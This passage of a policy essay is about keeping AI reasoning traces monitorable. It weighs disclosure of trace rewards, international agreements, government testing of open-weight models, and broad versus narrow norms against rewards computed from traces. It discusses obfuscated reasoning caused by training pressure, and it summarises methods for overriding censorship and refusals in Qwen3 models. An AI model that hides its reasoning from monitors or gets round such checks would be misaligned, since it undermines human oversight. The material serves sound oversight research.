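The five indicators don't include whether a developer trains on its traces. Davies and Bearman scored 21 candidate measures from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, and gave "optimization pressure on CoT" a 5 for informativeness. They call it the best-documented cause of obfuscated reasoning. But it got only 1 for external verifiability and 12 out of 25 overall, while tests that reword a trace to check for hidden content got 20. Outsiders can't verify what a company says about its training, and companies regard the details as commercially sensitive. A developer could therefore report all five indicators without mentioning a language reward.

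Open-weight developers have almost the opposite record. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia voluntarily published their reward formulas, but none of them published a test of monitorability. Open weights also satisfy most of the first indicator automatically, because outsiders can run the legibility and faithfulness tests themselves. Outsiders most need the developer to describe the training. A useful disclosure from these companies might be a single paragraph listing every reward, filter and grader that read the trace. Davies and Bearman briefly make a related suggestion, that companies disclose their internal policies on monitorability.

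Disclosure is supposed to help companies coordinate by assuring each one that its competitors are also making sacrifices to preserve monitorability. Davies and Bearman limit that argument to American developers. The argument would be weaker for OpenAI and DeepSeek, since neither has much reason to trust what the other discloses. Publicity has limits within the United States too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after reporting that it was harder to monitor, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough.

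### Agreements and outside testing

Delaney and colleagues describe voluntary agreements, domestic regulation and international agreements, with stronger measures where the monitorability tax is higher. A voluntary agreement could work for language rewards, where the tax is probably low. For content penalties, the tax may include legal risk, and a company won't promise to take that risk just because competitors in another country have asked it to.

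Any agreement on trace rewards would also be hard to verify. An inspector with the weights can see that a model reasons in consistent English but can't tell whether this came from a reward, a filter or good example traces. Delaney and colleagues want governments to build the means of verification before they need them. For trace rewards, those means would have to include access to training code and records, which companies guard more closely than weights they have already published.

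Testing the finished model is easier. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried to get true answers from Qwen3 models that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. They tried writing the start of the model's reply, removing the markers that normally frame a conversation, erasing the internal signal associated with refusing, and fine-tuning the models on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Several of these methods made the models much more truthful, though none eliminated the falsehoods. Outsiders can use all of these methods on an open-weight model, but can't use most of them on a closed one.

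The researchers found that turning on visible reasoning made no significant difference to how honest the answers were. They also left out a distilled 70-billion-parameter R1 model because it made far fewer false statements than R1 itself, possibly because its Llama base had never been censored. So a tester can't assume that a model built from R1's traces has R1's faults, or that its traces are as informative as R1's.

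Governments have begun to test Chinese models as well. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counts five reports on them by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, between January 2025 and August 2026. The centre and the UK AI Security Institute also assessed Kimi K3 together and published within days. The centre's earlier work on R1 was less useful because the results stayed inside the department for months, although the tests were done within a week of the model's release. These evaluations focused on security weaknesses and political bias. Adding tests of monitorability would take fairly little work, since OpenAI has released most of its own.

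However, a low test score shows that a model is hard to monitor, but not why, and testers can rarely compare the model with a copy trained without the reward. They also usually get the weights when everyone else does, and nobody can recall weights already downloaded.

### Rules set by governments and customers

The House Homeland Security Committee wants Congress to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Smalley reports that its other recommendations include systematic evaluation and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. A ban would reduce the number of Americans who depend on Chinese traces, but it would give DeepSeek no reason to train differently. It might even remove one, because a company that can't sell to the government under any conditions has nothing to gain from meeting its standards. A bill of materials looks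 more promising because it would let customers see which model is inside a product, and it could also record who has retrained the traces and how.

Large customers could ask for that without a law. Just Security describes how American standards for protecting sensitive information began as voluntary guidance and later became a condition of defence contracts. A standard on trace training could spread the same way, first among cloud companies and then in public procurement. Cloud companies ask for little now. Microsoft hosts Chinese open-weight models, but it says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves risk assessment to the customer.

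Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot wrote that clause for its own benefit, but a host could use the negotiation to ask which graders read the reasoning traces. In the inequality, a customer who pays for monitorable models raises b for both Chinese and American developers.

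### A broad norm or a narrow one?

A broad norm would rule out every reward computed from the trace. Under a narrow norm, developers would avoid content penalties but could reward language consistency and legibility if they disclosed those rewards and tested their effect on monitorability. The Forum's advice covers as much as the broad norm, but its qualifications make it much weaker than a rule.

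| Practice | Broad norm | Narrow norm |
|---|---|---|
| Language rewards like those of DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia | Ruled out | Allowed with disclosure and a test |
| Judge model that scores readability | Ruled out | Allowed on the same terms, but more likely to fail the test |
| R1's safety grader, which reads the trace | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Length penalty that counts the trace | Ruled out | Not covered; would need a rule of its own |
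| Filtering example traces for tidiness | Permitted, unless the norm extends to fine-tuning | Best treated like a readability reward |

The best argument for the broad norm is that a developer can follow it without difficult judgements. An engineer can check compliance by running the automated test that Redwood Research suggested, which alters only the trace. Nobody has to decide whether a complaint about rambling concerns the style of a trace or its content. The broad norm also protects against harms that nobody has measured. For example, practice in keeping to one language might teach a model to control its trace in other ways.

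The norm's supporters also worry that one exception will lead to others. Once a company's training code passes the trace to one scoring rule, adding another is easy. A company that wants traces in one language will probably also want them clear, and may then object to traces that seem confused or show guesswork. Alibaba's filter for Qwen3 removed incomprehensible traces in the same pass as traces that showed guesswork. DeepSeek's final reward for R1 added a word count to the score from a safety grader that read the trace.

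The evidence so far only partly supports this worry. Of the three developers that use language rewards, Mistral does not grade the content of the trace, and Nvidia does not pass finished traces to its reward model. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and any of them could change its practice with its next model.

The case for the narrow norm is that a word count is much less likely than a content penalty to teach a model to hide things. Under a rule that treats the two alike, DeepSeek would have to give up something its users like for an undemonstrated benefit, and it would probably refuse. Its word count would then already breach the rule, so adding a content penalty would do no further damage to its reputation. The narrow norm would allow the word count, so a content penalty would stand out.

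The broad norm would also forbid length penalties, which developers use to control computing costs. It could push developers to stop rewarding tidy traces and fine-tune on tidy examples instead, which carries much the same risk.

Engineers could adapt Redwood's test to the narrow norm by replacing an honest trace with one in the same language that admits to cheating, keeping the answer the same, and checking that the reward doesn't change. DeepSeek's word count would pass because it doesn't depend on meaning. R1's safety grader might well fail, and a readability judge could pass or fail. Passing wouldn't rule out an accidental link between language and disclosure, so the developer would still have to measure monitorability during training.

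That measurement is the weak point of the narrow norm. It requires training a second model without the reward, which is expensive at full size, and a developer could choose a lenient test or a small model that shows no effect. None of the three companies with language rewards would comply with the norm today. It will also be hard to check whether exceptions are spreading if developers describe their rewards as briefly as DeepSeek did in its outline of V4.
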